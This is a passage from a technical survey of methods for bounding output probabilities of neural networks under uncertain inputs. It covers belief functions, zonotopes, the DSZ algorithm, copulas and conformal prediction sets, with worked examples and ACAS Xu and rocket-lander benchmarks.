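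One test of the method used a robot arm that makes 1,000 slightly inaccurate movements. Based on the possible ranges alone, the arm's final horizontal position could be anywhere from 210.5 to 324.3. It stayed below 272 in all 100,000 simulations. The method took about 15 seconds to calculate an affine form with thousands of noise symbols, and it proved that the probability of reaching 272 is at most 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. Concentration inequalities can give loose bounds, because they use only limited information about each distribution.

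## Belief functions carried through neural networks, 2024

Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, combined the two lines of work by passing the focal elements of belief functions through a ReLU network. Each input has a p-box, so it may have an exact distribution, a distribution with uncertain parameters, or only a range. This gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that the outputs satisfy given linear inequalities. The first of the paper's three algorithms keeps a DSI for every neuron, the second puts DSIs on the noise symbols of a single zonotope, and the third passes many zonotopes through the network, each with its own probability mass.

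The task for the example network is to bound the probability that y1 ≤ -2 and y2 ≥ 2 when the inputs are independent and uniform. The exact values are P(y1 ≤ -2) = 0 and P(y2 ≥ 2) = 0.25. To work the example by hand, we give each input two focal elements, each with mass 0.5: [-2, 0] and [0, 2] for x1, and [-1, 0] and [0, 1] for x2.

### A DSI for every neuron

The first algorithm is IBP with a DSI in place of each interval. For every neuron, it multiplies the DSIs of the previous layer by the weights, adds the results one at a time, and adds the bias. It then applies ReLU by replacing each focal interval [a, b] with [max(0, a), max(0, b)] without changing its mass.

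A graph records which quantities may depend on each other. The algorithm multiplies masses when it adds independent quantities and otherwise uses the rule for unknown dependence. Neurons in the first hidden layer usually share inputs, so from the second layer on, every addition uses that rule. The program also merges focal intervals after each addition to limit their number.

In the example, x1 - x2 has the same four focal intervals as x1 + x2. Merging them in pairs gives [-3, 1] and [-1, 3], which ReLU turns into [0, 1] and [0, 3]. The second hidden neuron has the same DSI. Since both neurons depend on both inputs, the output layer has to allow for unknown dependence. The results, with mass 0.5 on each interval, are

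y1: [-3, 1] and [-1, 3],

y2: [0, 4] and [0, 6].

Only one of the intervals for y1 contains values of -2 or less, so P(y1 ≤ -2) lies between 0 and 0.5. Both intervals for y2 contain values on either side of 2, so P(y2 ≥ 2) could be anything from 0 to 1. Keeping all four intervals gives the same bounds, so merging did not widen them.

A DSI describes one output at a time, so a property with several inequalities requires combining their separate bounds. The published formula takes the smallest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. The upper bound is sound, because several conditions together are never more likely than any one of them. The lower bound is not sound in general, since two events with probability 0.5 each may never occur together. The Fréchet lower bound would be sound. In the example, the published formula and the Fréchet bound both give a lower bound of 0.

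### One zonotope with DSIs on its noise symbols

The second algorithm applies the probabilistic affine forms of Bouissou and colleagues to a network. It encloses all the focal elements in one box and passes this box through the network as a zonotope, using the DeepZ step for ReLU. It assigns the input symbols their DSIs and adds up the terms only at the end.

The zonotope pass for the example network gave

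y1 = -ε2 + 0.75·ε3 - 0.75·ε4,

y2 = 1.5 + 2·ε1 + 0.75·ε3 + 0.75·ε4.

The input symbols ε1 and ε2 each have mass 0.5 on [-1, 0] and 0.5 on [0, 1]. The ReLU symbols ε3 and ε4 have all their mass on [-1, 1]. Adding the terms gives mass 0.5 to each of these intervals:

y1: [-2.5, 1.5] and [-1.5, 2.5],

y2: [-2, 3] and [0, 5].

The probability bounds are again [0, 0.5] and [0, 1].

The ReLU symbols have distributions because the inputs determine their values. Here, ε3 = |x1 - x2|/1.5 - 1, which is positive only 28% of the time if the inputs are uniform. Bouissou and colleagues calculated a DSI for each error symbol of this kind. Goubault and Putot instead treat the distribution as unknown and use the whole interval [-1, 1], which they call sound but conservative. This also simplifies the final addition, because adding an interval with mass 1 gives the same result under any dependence between ε3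 and the other symbols.

### One zonotope for each combination of focal elements

The third algorithm, DSZ, divides the problem before the first layer:

1. Take one focal interval from each input, and form the box of these intervals. Do this for every possible combination.
2. Give each box the product of its intervals' masses.
3. Pass each box through the network as a separate zonotope, keeping its mass.
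4. Calculate the belief and plausibility of the event, with the output zonotopes as focal elements.

The example has four boxes with mass 0.25 each. In the box where x1 is in [0, 2] and x2 is in [0, 1], we write x1 = 1 + ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε2. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 3], so the second hidden neuron is stable. The difference x1 - x2 lies in [-1, 2], which gives slope 2/3 and μ = 1/3. The outputs are

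y1 = -5/6 - (1/3)·ε1 - (5/6)·ε2 + (1/3)·ε3,

y2 = 13/6 + (5/3)·ε1 + (1/6)·ε2 + (1/3)·ε3.

The same calculation for the other boxes gives these ranges:

| x1 | x2 | Range of y1 | Range of y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-2, 0] | [-1, 0] | [-0.67, 1] | [-0.67, 1] |
| [-2, 0] | [0, 1] | [-1, 0.67] | [-0.67, 1] |
| [0, 2] | [-1, 0] | [-0.67, 2.33] | [0, 4.33] |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [-2.33, 0.67] | [0, 4.33] |

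Only the last zonotope reaches y1 = -2, so P(y1 ≤ -2) is at most 0.25. The last two reach y2 = 2, so P(y2 ≥ 2) is at most 0.5. Both lower bounds are 0. Because each zonotope describes both outputs, we can also test the two inequalities together, and the probability that both hold is at most 0.25.

These bounds are loose for uniform inputs, but they are the tightest possible if we know only the four masses and that the inputs are independent. For example, x1 could equal 2 whenever it falls in [0, 2], and x2 could equal 1 whenever it falls in [0, 1]. Then y2 ≥ 2 has probability 0.5 and y1 ≤ -2 has probability 0.25.

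### Why the bounds are sound

The proof for DSZ starts with each input's probability level, F(x), where F is the input's true CDF. For a continuous distribution, this level is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each focal interval comes from a part of the probability scale whose length equals the interval's mass, and the interval contains the input whenever F(x) falls in that part.

If the inputs are independent, so are their levels, and the probability that the levels select a particular combination of focal intervals is the product of the intervals' masses. The input vector then lies in the box formed by those intervals. Because zonotope propagation is sound, the output vector lies in the zonotope Z computed from that box.

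Now take any output event S. If Z lies inside S, the event certainly occurs. If Z does not meet S, the event cannot occur. Adding up the masses in these two cases gives

Bel(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ Pl(S).

The implementation tests each linear inequality by its range over the zonotope. It counts the zonotope's mass towards the lower bound if every inequality holds throughout the zonotope, and excludes that mass from the upper bound if some inequality holds nowhere in the zonotope. A zonotope can lie entirely outside the event even though each inequality holds somewhere in it. The implementation then still includes the zonotope's mass in the upper bound, which remains sound.

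The algorithm with a DSI per neuron is sound layer by layer, because each rule for addition, merging or ReLU produces a DSI that includes the true distribution if the DSIs before it did. The algorithm with a single zonotope is sound because, for every input, some values of the ReLU symbols in [-1, 1] reproduce the network's output exactly, and the final additions cover every distribution of those values.

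### Independence and the number of zonotopes

DSZ requires independent inputs because, without independence, the masses of the separate inputs do not determine the masses of the boxes. Suppose x1 and x2 always fall in their upper intervals together. The box where both are high then has mass 0.5 instead of 0.25. If x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 whenever both are high, P(y1 ≤ -2) is 0.5, so the bound of 0.25 is wrong.

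The other two algorithms can allow for unknown dependence between the inputs. With 100 focal elements per input, allowing for it widens the DSI bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) from [0.05, 0.52] to [0, 1]. The single zonotope gives [0, 0.76] in both cases because its form for y2 contains ε1 but not ε2, so dependence between the inputs doesn't affect that bound.

With n focal elements for each of d inputs, DSZ needs nᵈ zonotopes. That is a million for two inputs with 1,000 elements each, and 10 billion for five inputs with 100 each. The number does not grow inside the network, and a program can process the zonotopes in parallel, but the method is practical only for networks with few inputs that matter.

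### Finer discretisation

The next table shows how the bounds in the example change as the number of focal elements increases. The inputs are uniform and independent, and each cell gives the bounds on P(y1 ≤ -2), then those on P(y2 ≥ 2).

| Elements per input | DSI per neuron | Single zonotope | DSZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 0.5], [0, 1] | [0, 0.5], [0, 1] | [0, 0.25], [0, 0.5] |
| 10 | [0, 0.2], [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.3], [0, 0.8] | [0, 0.03], [0.2, 0.3] |
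| 100 | [0, 0.07], [0.05, 0.52] | [0, 0.26], [0, 0.76] | [0, 0.0014], [0.25, 0.26] |
| 1,000 | [0, 0.063], [0.062, 0.502] | [0, 0.251], [0, 0.751] | [0, 0.000003], [0.25, 0.251] |
| Exact | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.25 |

With 1,000 elements, the calculations took 2.4 seconds for DSIs, 1.2 for the single zonotope and 3 for DSZ, the only one of the three that approaches the exact probabilities.

The DSI method loses the relation between h1 and h2. As the number of focal elements grows, it approaches the exact distribution of each hidden neuron, but its bounds must still hold for any dependence between them. Since h2 is never negative, y2 ≥ 2 is certain when h1 ≥ 2, which has probability 1/16. The event y2 ≥ 2 can occur only if h1 or h2 is at least 1. Each of these has probability 1/4, so the probability that at least one occurs is at most 1/2. Adding focal elements therefore cannot make the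 bounds tighter than [0.0625, 0.5].

The single zonotope keeps the relation but has to cover the ReLU error over the whole input rectangle. Because ε3 and ε4 can take any value in [-1, 1], its form for y2 ranges from x1 to x1 + 3. Under this form, y2 can reach 2 whenever x1 ≥ -1, which has probability 0.75, but must reach 2 only when x1 = 2. The limit is therefore [0, 0.75].

In DSZ, finer focal elements also make the boxes smaller, which reduces the ReLU error in each zonotope. For exact input distributions, the undecided zonotopes eventually lie in a thin layer around the boundary of the event. If this boundary has probability zero, the gap between the two bounds tends to zero. With 1,000 elements, 250 of the intervals for x1 lie in [1, 2], where y2 ≥ 2. One more interval ends exactly at 1, which is why the upper bound is 0.251.

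The upper bound of 0.000003 on P(y1 ≤ -2) is probably a rounding effect. In exact arithmetic, 251 of the million zonotopes touch the line y1 = -2, so the bound should be 0.000251. Floating-point rounding seems to have moved most of these zonotopes slightly above -2. The true probability is 0, so the published bound is still correct here, but the method's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic or outward rounding.

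### Truncated and imprecise inputs

Goubault and Putot also tested normal inputs with a standard deviation of one third of the distance from the centre to the end of the range. They describe these distributions as truncated, which usually means that values outside the range are discarded and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The program instead clips the focal intervals to the range, which moves the probability of the tails to the endpoints.

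This makes a visible difference with 1,000 elements, for which DSZ gives [0.066, 0.067] for P(y2 ≥ 2) and [0.00006, 0.00011] for P(y1 ≤ -2). The exact probabilities are 0.0668 and 0.00009 with the tails at the endpoints, both within the bounds, and 0.0656 and 0 with rescaling, both outside them. The bounds are therefore valid for the distribution the program uses, but not for the usual truncated normal distribution.

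For imprecise inputs, even DSZ may not converge to the best possible bounds. Suppose x1 is uniform on [-2, 2] but we know only that x2 lies in [-1, 1]. We can divide the distribution of x1 into arbitrarily narrow focal elements, but x2 has a single focal element of width 2. When x1 is between 0 and 1, the exact range of y2 is [2x1, x1 + 1]. y2 ≥ 1 is certain when x1 ≥ 0.5 and possible when x1 ≥ 0, so its probability lies between 0.375 and 0.5.

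The zonotope for x1 = t gives y2 the range [t(t + 1), t + 1]. Its lower end reaches 1 only at t = 0.618, so the lower probability bound tends to 0.345 instead of 0.375. We could remove this gap by splitting the interval for x2 into pieces without giving each piece its own mass. A focal element would then count towards the lower bound only if all its pieces lay inside the event. The published comparisons use exact distributions, so they do not show how large the gap is in bigger networks.

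### ACAS Xu

Goubault and Putot compared DSZ with ProbStar, the closest existing method, which attaches normal distributions to star sets. They tested both on ACAS Xu property 2, using independent normal inputs centred in the input ranges, and bounded the probability of a violation, which occurs when "clear of conflict" has the highest score.

The number of focal elements for each input was chosen by hand, based on the relative widths of the input ranges. The five inputs received 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 elements, which makes 600,000 zonotopes. All nine networks used the same division.

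The ProbStar intervals in the table come from runs that drop branches with a probability below 10⁻⁵. The last column gives the single value ProbStar returns when it drops no branches.

| Network | DSZ | Time | ProbStar, threshold 10⁻⁵ | Time | ProbStar, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | [0, 0.0200] | 46 s | [0.0000028, 0.0528] | 207 s | 0.000019 |
| 2-2 | [0.0042, 0.0809] | 48 s | [0.0195, 0.0940] | 299 s | 0.0354 |
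| 2-9 | [0, 0.0775] | 51 s | [0.0003, 0.1070] | 505 s | 0.0010 |
| 3-1 | [0.0165, 0.0879] | 44 s | [0.0305, 0.0726] | 203 s | 0.0445 |
| 3-6 | [0.0167, 0.1111] | 52 s | [0.0208, 0.1069] | 452 s | 0.0336 |
| 3-7 | [0.0001, 0.1361] | 44 s | [0.0023, 0.0750] | 331 s | 0.0040 |
| 4-1 | [0.00001, 0.0535] | 41 s | [0.0010, 0.0716] | 305 s | 0.0023 |
| 4-7 | [0.0129, 0.1056] | 44 s | [0.0208, 0.1081] | 419 s | 0.0410 |
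| 5-3 | [0, 0.0394] | 40 s | [0.0000000016, 0.0326] | 140 s | 0.0000000018 |

DSZ gave the narrower interval on networks 1-6, 2-9 and 4-1, and ProbStar did on the other six. The largest difference was on network 3-7, where the DSZ interval was almost twice as wide as ProbStar's. The average widths were similar, 0.074 for DSZ and 0.069 for ProbStar. ProbStar had the higher lower bound on every network, but DSZ had the lower upper bound on five of the nine, and the upper bound matters more for proving that violations are rare.

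Choosing the division by hand makes the method less practical, so Goubault and Putot also tried a simple automatic procedure. It starts with one focal element per input and uses a basic sensitivity analysis to decide which input to divide further. They set it to stop once the probability interval was narrower than 0.05. On network 1-6, it ended with 5, 81, 38, 5 and 5 focal elements for the five inputs and gave the bounds [0, 0.0276]. The search took 112 seconds. It was slower than the hand-chosen division and gave a slightly wider interval, but it was still faster than ProbStar and gave a narrower interval.

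### ProbStar's exact values

Because ProbStar estimates probabilities numerically, even its figures without a threshold are not exact. When Goubault and Putot repeated the calculation for network 1-6, the result changed with the number of processor cores:

| Run | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Published by ProbStar's developers | 0.0000187 |
| Rerun, 8 cores | 0.0000156 |
| Rerun, 4 cores | 0.0000068 |
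| Rerun, 1 core | 0.0000072 |

The differences are tiny in absolute terms, but the largest value is nearly three times the smallest.

Two further tests show larger errors. For the inputs of property 3 on network 1-7 and of property 4 on network 1-9, DSZ proved in a quarter of a second or less that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score with probability 1, using only 3,000 zonotopes for each. ProbStar's intervals were [0.9801, 0.9804] and [0.9796, 0.9800], while its figures without a threshold were 0.9769 and 0.9892. Neither figure lies in the corresponding interval, so in each test the interval, the figure or both must be wrong.

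ProbStar's figures are below 1 partly because the two methods treat the tails differently. Property 4 fixes one of the five inputs, and the probability that four independent normal variables all stay within three standard deviations is 0.9973⁴, or 0.9892. This matches ProbStar's second figure, which suggests that ProbStar leaves out the probability outside the input box, while DSZ moves it to the edges. With five varying inputs, this can change a result by up to 0.013, which is small compared with most of the interval widths for property 2 but large compared with a violation probability of 0.00002.

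### The rocket lander

DSZ had a clearer advantage on the two networks that control a simulated rocket landing. The properties are the two that require the network to correct a tilt. The division produced 1.8 million zonotopes. (The published list gives focal element counts for 11 inputs, although the paper describes the networks as having nine.)

| Network and property | DSZ | Time | ProbStar, threshold 10⁻⁵ | Time |
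|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, property 1 | [0, 0.0339] | 78 s | [0.000000004, 0.0675] | 1,159 s |
| 0, property 2 | [0, 0.0135] | 84 s | [0, 0.1053] | 2,216 s |
| 1, property 1 | [0, 0.0199] | 81 s | [0, 0.0536] | 1,230 s |
| 1, property 2 | [0, 0.0006] | 69 s | [0, 0.0162] | 449 s |

The DSZ intervals were 2 to 29 times narrower, and the calculations were 6 to 26 times faster. Without a threshold, ProbStar took between 25 minutes and 3.6 hours and estimated every violation probability to be below 0.0000001.

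### Speed and tightness

Goubault and Putot claim a better trade-off between tightness and efficiency than related work. Their results support this for the rocket lander, where DSZ was both faster and tighter. For ACAS Xu, the support comes mainly from DSZ's speed, because ProbStar's intervals were narrower on most of the networks.

The times in the tables come from different computers, and ProbStar's developers used a slightly faster one with up to eight cores. DSZ's advantage was larger in the rerun on a single machine. For network 1-6 with a threshold of 10⁻⁵, ProbStar took 1,489 seconds on one core and 425 seconds on eight. DSZ, whose implementation does not run in parallel, took 46 seconds.

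DSZ could use the time it saves to divide the inputs more finely. The undecided zonotopes lie mostly near the boundary of the event, so their total probability should shrink roughly in proportion to the width of the boxes. If we divide all five inputs equally, using ten times as many zonotopes makes the boxes only about 1.6 times narrower. By this rough estimate, DSZ would give tighter bounds than ProbStar on four of the six networks where its bounds were looser, but not on 3-1 or 3-7.

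In a follow-up, Chwiałkowski and colleagues describe DSZ as conservative because it propagates sets. They instead cover the input p-boxes with samples and pass these through the network, with error bounds that depend on the density of the covering. They apply this method to ACAS Xu, both as a standalone verifier and to estimate part of the excess in the DSZ bounds.

A fixed grid also wastes computation. If the input distributions are exact, DSZ amounts to running a zonotope analysis on each cell and adding up cell probabilities. Its upper bound of 0.02 on network 1-6 means it ruled out a violation in 98% of the cells, many of which could have been larger. Branch and bound avoids much of this work by splitting only the undecided cells. The 2024 comparison does not include such a method, and the later results from Li and colleagues concern a different unsafe condition, so it is unclear from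 the published figures which approach is better for exact distributions. An advantage of focal elements is that they may overlap, so DSZ can also handle p-boxes.

The bounds are still too loose to prove that failures are very rare. The lecture slides by Goubault and Putot give a failure probability below 0.00001 as an example of a requirement in transport. With 600,000 zonotopes of equal mass, DSZ could prove this only if it ruled out failure in all but five of them. On network 1-6, it could not rule out failure in about 12,000.

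## Uncertain dependence between inputs, 2025 and 2026

Not knowing how the inputs depend on each other can make probability bounds useless. On the example network, with uniform inputs of 100 focal elements each, this uncertainty widens the DSI bounds on P(y2 ≥ 2) from [0.05, 0.52] to [0, 1], although the true probability is 0.25 either way. DSZ gives much tighter bounds but requires independence. Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024), in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs*, warn that analysts who assume independence without evidence can seriously underestimate risks.

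### Copulas

A copula describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. It uses the probability levels F(X) from the soundness proof for DSZ, where F is the CDF of X. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that the level of one variable is at most u and the level of the other is at most v. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every pair of variables has a copula C for which

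P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F_X(x), F_Y(y)).

The table shows three copulas for the uniform inputs of the example network.

| Copula | Formula | Relation between the inputs | P(y1 ≤ -1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | max(0, u + v - 1) | x1 = -2·x2 | 0 |
| Π | u·v | Independent | 0.109 |
| M | min(u, v) | x1 = 2·x2 | 0.25 |

Every copula for two variables lies between W and M, the Fréchet bounds written for levels. A correlation coefficient contains much less information than a copula. If X is uniform on [-1, 1] and Y = 2|X| - 1, then Y is also uniform on [-1, 1] and the correlation is zero, although X determines Y.

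To calculate with a copula, we need the probability that the two levels fall in a rectangle [u1, u2] × [v1, v2]. This is the copula volume

C(u2, v2) - C(u1, v2) - C(u2, v1) + C(u1, v1).

A focal interval for each input corresponds to such a rectangle, so its copula volume is the mass of the box formed by the two intervals. If we split both inputs of the example at zero and write q for C(0.5, 0.5), the masses are

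| | x2 in [-1, 0] | x2 in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| x1 in [-2, 0] | q | 0.5 - q |
| x1 in [0, 2] | 0.5 - q | q |

For independent inputs, q is 0.25, which gives the equal masses that DSZ used. It is 0 for W and 0.5 for M. A Gaussian copula, which describes the dependence between jointly normal variables, gives q = 0.10 when the correlation is -0.8. Only the zonotope for the last box could reach y1 = -2, so P(y1 ≤ -2) is at most q.

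The soundness proof for DSZ still holds with these masses, because it requires only the probability that the input levels select each box. Gray and colleagues use copula volumes in this way for systems of differential equations, with p-boxes for the initial state. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda list combining copulas with zonotopes for neural networks as future work. Their current method combines copulas with intervals.

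### Coupled DSIs

At the seminar of SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probabilities, Goubault and colleagues presented a method that represents each layer with a DSI for each neuron and one copula for the dependence between the neurons. The original DSI method has no such copula, so from the second hidden layer on, it must allow for any dependence between neurons.

The coupled method starts with a known copula for the inputs and treats each affine layer as follows:

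1. Take every combination of one focal interval per neuron, and find its mass from the copula volume.
2. Use interval arithmetic to find the interval that this combination gives for each neuron of the next layer.
3. Record in an index map which combination led to which intervals.
4. Add the masses of all combinations that led to the same group of intervals. Cumulative sums of these joint masses give the copula of the new layer.

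In the example, the box with x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [0, 1] gives [-1, 2] for x1 - x2 and [0, 3] for x1 + x2. The index map keeps these two intervals paired. The original DSI method also has to allow for both neurons having the interval [0, 3], although no box produces that pair.

Strictly increasing activations such as tanh and sigmoid preserve probability levels and therefore the copula, so the method only has to transform the interval endpoints. ReLU is harder because it turns all negative values into zero. If a neuron outputs zero with probability 0.5, all levels below 0.5 correspond to zero, so the distribution does not determine the copula there. With imprecise inputs, the probability of zero is also uncertain. The method therefore merges the focal intervals that contain zero or negative values into one interval that starts at zero, and evaluates the copula only above the merged levels.

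This merger can lose a lot of precision. With two focal elements per input, every interval in the first layer of the example contains zero or negative values. Merging them leaves only [0, 3] for each hidden neuron, which is the IBP result, and P(y2 ≥ 2) can be anything from 0 to 1. If we instead apply ReLU to the four pairs of intervals and keep their masses, y2 lies in [0, 1] for two pairs and in [0, 5] for the other two. P(y2 ≥ 2) is then at most 0.5, as with DSZ. This calculation is also sound, so the merger is necessary only because the method represents the dependence by a copula.

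The published results for P(y2 ≥ 2) use independent inputs:

| Inputs and focal elements | DSI | Coupled DSI | DSZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Uniform, 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.35] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| Uniform, 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0.23, 0.27] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| Uniform, 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0.248, 0.252] | [0.25, 0.251] |
| Normal, 10 | [0, 0.27] | [0, 0.98] | [0, 0.1] |
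| Normal, 100 | [0, 0.186] | [0.05, 0.23] | [0.06, 0.07] |
| Normal, 1,000 | [0.003, 0.182] | [0.064, 0.093] | [0.066, 0.067] |

With uniform inputs, the coupled method approaches the exact value of 0.25, while the original DSI method does not. With normal inputs and 1,000 elements, the coupled method's interval is 29 times as wide as DSZ's, and the method takes 3.9 seconds compared with 1.7 for DSZ. Goubault and colleagues describe its performance as on par with DSZ, which fits the uniform results better than the normal ones.

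With ten normal elements, the coupled method has a much worse upper bound than the original one because of the merger. The focal elements have equal masses, so the ones in the tails are wide. The highest is [0.85, 2] for x1 and [0.43, 1] for x2, and their difference ranges from -0.15 to 1.57. Because this range extends slightly below zero, it becomes part of the merged interval, which then reaches 1.57. The same happens in the other hidden neuron, so the two values can add up to more than 2.

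The main reason to use the coupled method is that it accepts correlated inputs, although this comparison does not test that ability. It also gives joint probabilities for several outputs. But interval arithmetic still causes the wrapping effect, and the resulting overestimation grows with the depth of the network.

### Train-braking networks

Goubault and colleagues applied coupled DSIs to sigmoid networks trained to reproduce the braking behaviour of the European Train Control System. The networks have one to eight layers and were all trained on the same data. Their inputs are the positions of two trains and the speed of the first, while the second stands still. Each network outputs one score for braking and one for not braking, and it advises braking if the braking score is at least as high as the other.

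The four test scenarios were:

| Scenario | Positions of the trains | Speed | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both in [0, 50,000] | [0, 150] | Depends on the input |
| B | As in A, with the first position greater than the second | [0, 150] | Depends on the input |
| C | 15,000 and 35,000 | [25, 150] | Never brake |
| D | Both in [0, 800] | [25, 150] | Always brake |

For each network, they bounded the probability of braking, first with exact uniform distributions and then with normal distributions whose parameters were uncertain. They published the bounds only as graphs. Scenarios C and D are the most informative because the correct probability of braking is 0 in C and 1 in D. If the upper bound in C were 0.1, for example, the network would brake unnecessarily at most 10% of the time. A lower bound above 0 in C would prove that the network sometimes gives the wrong advice.

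Scenario B shows that a constraint between inputs can change their individual distributions as well as their copula. If both positions were uniform on the same range, they would have the same mean, so the first could not always be greater than the second. If we start with independent uniform positions and keep only the pairs in which the first is greater, the mean of the first rises from 25,000 to about 33,300 and the mean of the second falls to about 16,700.

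### Masses and copulas known only within bounds

Few users know the exact copula of their inputs. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification*, from June 2026, extends the coupled method to copulas and masses known only within bounds.

An interval belief structure gives each focal element i a range [a_i, b_i] for its mass m_i. At least one choice of masses within these ranges must sum to one, so the lower limits must sum to at most one and the upper limits to at least one. Normalisation removes the values that cannot occur in any such choice:

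max(a_i, 1 - Σ b_j) ≤ m_i ≤ min(b_i, 1 - Σ a_j),

where both sums run over all other elements. Suppose x1 lies in [-2, 0] with probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and in [0, 2] with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Since the second mass is at least 0.4, the first is at most 0.6. After normalisation, both ranges are [0.4, 0.6].

An imprecise copula is a pair of functions L and U with L(u, v) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ U(u, v), where C is the unknown true copula. If L = W and U = M, nothing is known about the dependence. If L = U, the copula is known exactly. At least one copula must also lie between the bounds, which is not guaranteed even if L ≤ U everywhere.

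To bound the mass of a rectangle, the method uses L or U at each corner, depending on the corner's sign in the copula volume:

lower volume = L(u2, v2) + L(u1, v1) - U(u1, v2) - U(u2, v1),

upper volume = U(u2, v2) + U(u1, v1) - L(u1, v2) - L(u2, v1).

The lower volume can be negative, which gives no information because a mass is always at least zero. The masses are imprecise, so the edges of the rectangle are uncertain too. The method therefore uses the smallest possible rectangle for the lower volume and the largest for the upper volume.

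In the example, let x1 have the two masses above, and let x2 have mass exactly 0.5 on each of [-1, 0] and [0, 1]. Suppose the inputs tend to be high together, but we don't know how strongly, so L = uv and U = min(u, v). For the box where both inputs are in their upper intervals, the smallest rectangle is [0.6, 1] × [0.5, 1] and the largest is [0.4, 1] × [0.5, 1]. The volumes are

lower: 1 + 0.3 - 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.2,

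upper: 1 + 0.4 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.5.

The same calculation for the other boxes gives

| x1 | x2 | Mass | Range of x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-2, 0] | [-1, 0] | [0.2, 0.5] | [-3, 0] |
| [-2, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.3] | [-2, 1] |
| [0, 2] | [-1, 0] | [0, 0.3] | [-1, 2] |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0.2, 0.5] | [0, 3] |

Only the last range is entirely non-negative, so P(x1 + x2 ≥ 0) is at least 0.2. With unknown dependence, the lower bound was zero.

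The method computes two lower bounds on the probability of an event and uses the larger. The first is the sum of the lower masses of the focal elements inside the event. The second is 1 minus the sum of the upper masses of all the other focal elements. For x1 + x2 ≤ 2, the first is 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.2 and the second is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, so the probability is at least 0.5. Upper bounds work the same way, but with the focal elements that intersect the event instead of those inside it.

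The same rule gives bounds on the copula of the next layer. To check an output property, the method adds an affine layer that computes the weighted sum in the property, then reads off the property's belief and plausibility.

Storing a separate range for each mass loses some information. In the table, the upper masses of the two boxes with x1 in [0, 2] add up to 0.8, although x1 falls in that interval with probability at most 0.6. In general, the upper volumes of the parts add up to at least the upper volume of the whole. (The paper calls upper volumes super-additive, but this property is sub-additivity.)

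The ReLU merger is also still necessary, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. If two inputs have 100 focal intervals each, there are 10,000 combinations, so each hidden neuron can have 10,000 intervals. The grid for two such neurons then has 100 million cells. For a layer of 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, even two intervals per neuron give 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cells. The paper reports no implementation or benchmarks and suggests that a practical version may need better rules for merging focal elements.

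### Nested zonotopes fitted to data

A single set that covers all the inputs can represent their dependence through its shape, without a copula. In *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025) fit nested zonotopes to data. They use these sets for the prediction errors of networks that replace physical simulations, but the construction works for any vectors, including measurements of a network's inputs.

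The method first encloses a set of data points in a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G, usually a box aligned with the directions in which the data vary most. It then chooses a point p where the data are dense and shrinks the zonotope towards it. For α between 0 and 1, the shrunken zonotope has

centre (1 - α)c + αp and generator matrix (1 - α)G.

At α = 0 this is the original zonotope, and at α = 1 it is the single point p. To decide how far to shrink the set, we rank a separate group of calibration points by the largest α at which each is still inside. Suppose there are 99 calibration points and we choose the zonotope with the tenth-outermost on its boundary. A new point from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 points, and it can lie outside the zonotope only if it is one of the ten outermost. The zonotope therefore contains the new point with probability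 at least 90%.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which turns past errors or measurements into sets with guaranteed coverage. It assumes no particular distribution, but the points must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If a sensor ages or the weather changes after calibration, the guarantee no longer applies.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over conditions. With 99 calibration points from a continuous distribution, the resulting set's coverage falls below 85% about 6% of the time. A set could also contain every input in good weather and only half of those in bad weather, and still have 90% coverage if the weather is good 80% of the time. In the tests by Gray and colleagues, zonotopes with a 90% target contained between 87.3% and 90.2% of the test cases for four surrogate models.

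Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, fit the shape and size of the zonotope with the same data. They add uncertain terms to a network's outputs and some of its biases, then use a linear program to find the smallest ranges for these terms that let the predictions cover every calibration point. They can remove a few outliers first. The resulting sets were generally smaller than those built from a separate interval for each output, especially when the outputs were correlated, with similar coverage on test data.

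Fitting more parameters weakens the guarantee, because the set can fit the calibration points too closely. On five tasks with 1,000 calibration points and two outputs, the linear program fitted about 15 ranges for the zonotopes, compared with one per output for the separate intervals. With no outliers removed, the zonotopes are guaranteed at 90% confidence to cover at least 98.0% of new cases, and the intervals at least 99.6%. On the smallest data set, which had about 77 calibration points, the guaranteed coverage was 75% for the zonotopes and 95% for the intervals.

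Like the sensor guarantees discussed earlier, nested zonotopes with known coverage form a consonant belief function. For example, if two zonotopes have coverages of at least 50% and 90%, the inner one gets mass 0.5, the outer one gets 0.4, and the set of all possible inputs gets the remaining 0.1. Carrying this belief function through a network takes one analysis per set, however many inputs there are, while DSZ needs one for every combination of focal intervals. The resulting probability bounds depend on the coverage guarantee, so they hold only in the same average sense as that guarantee.

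Suppose that in the example network x1 is usually close to -2·x2, and that the 90% zonotope is

x1 = 1.6·ε1, x2 = -0.8·ε1 + 0.1·ε2.

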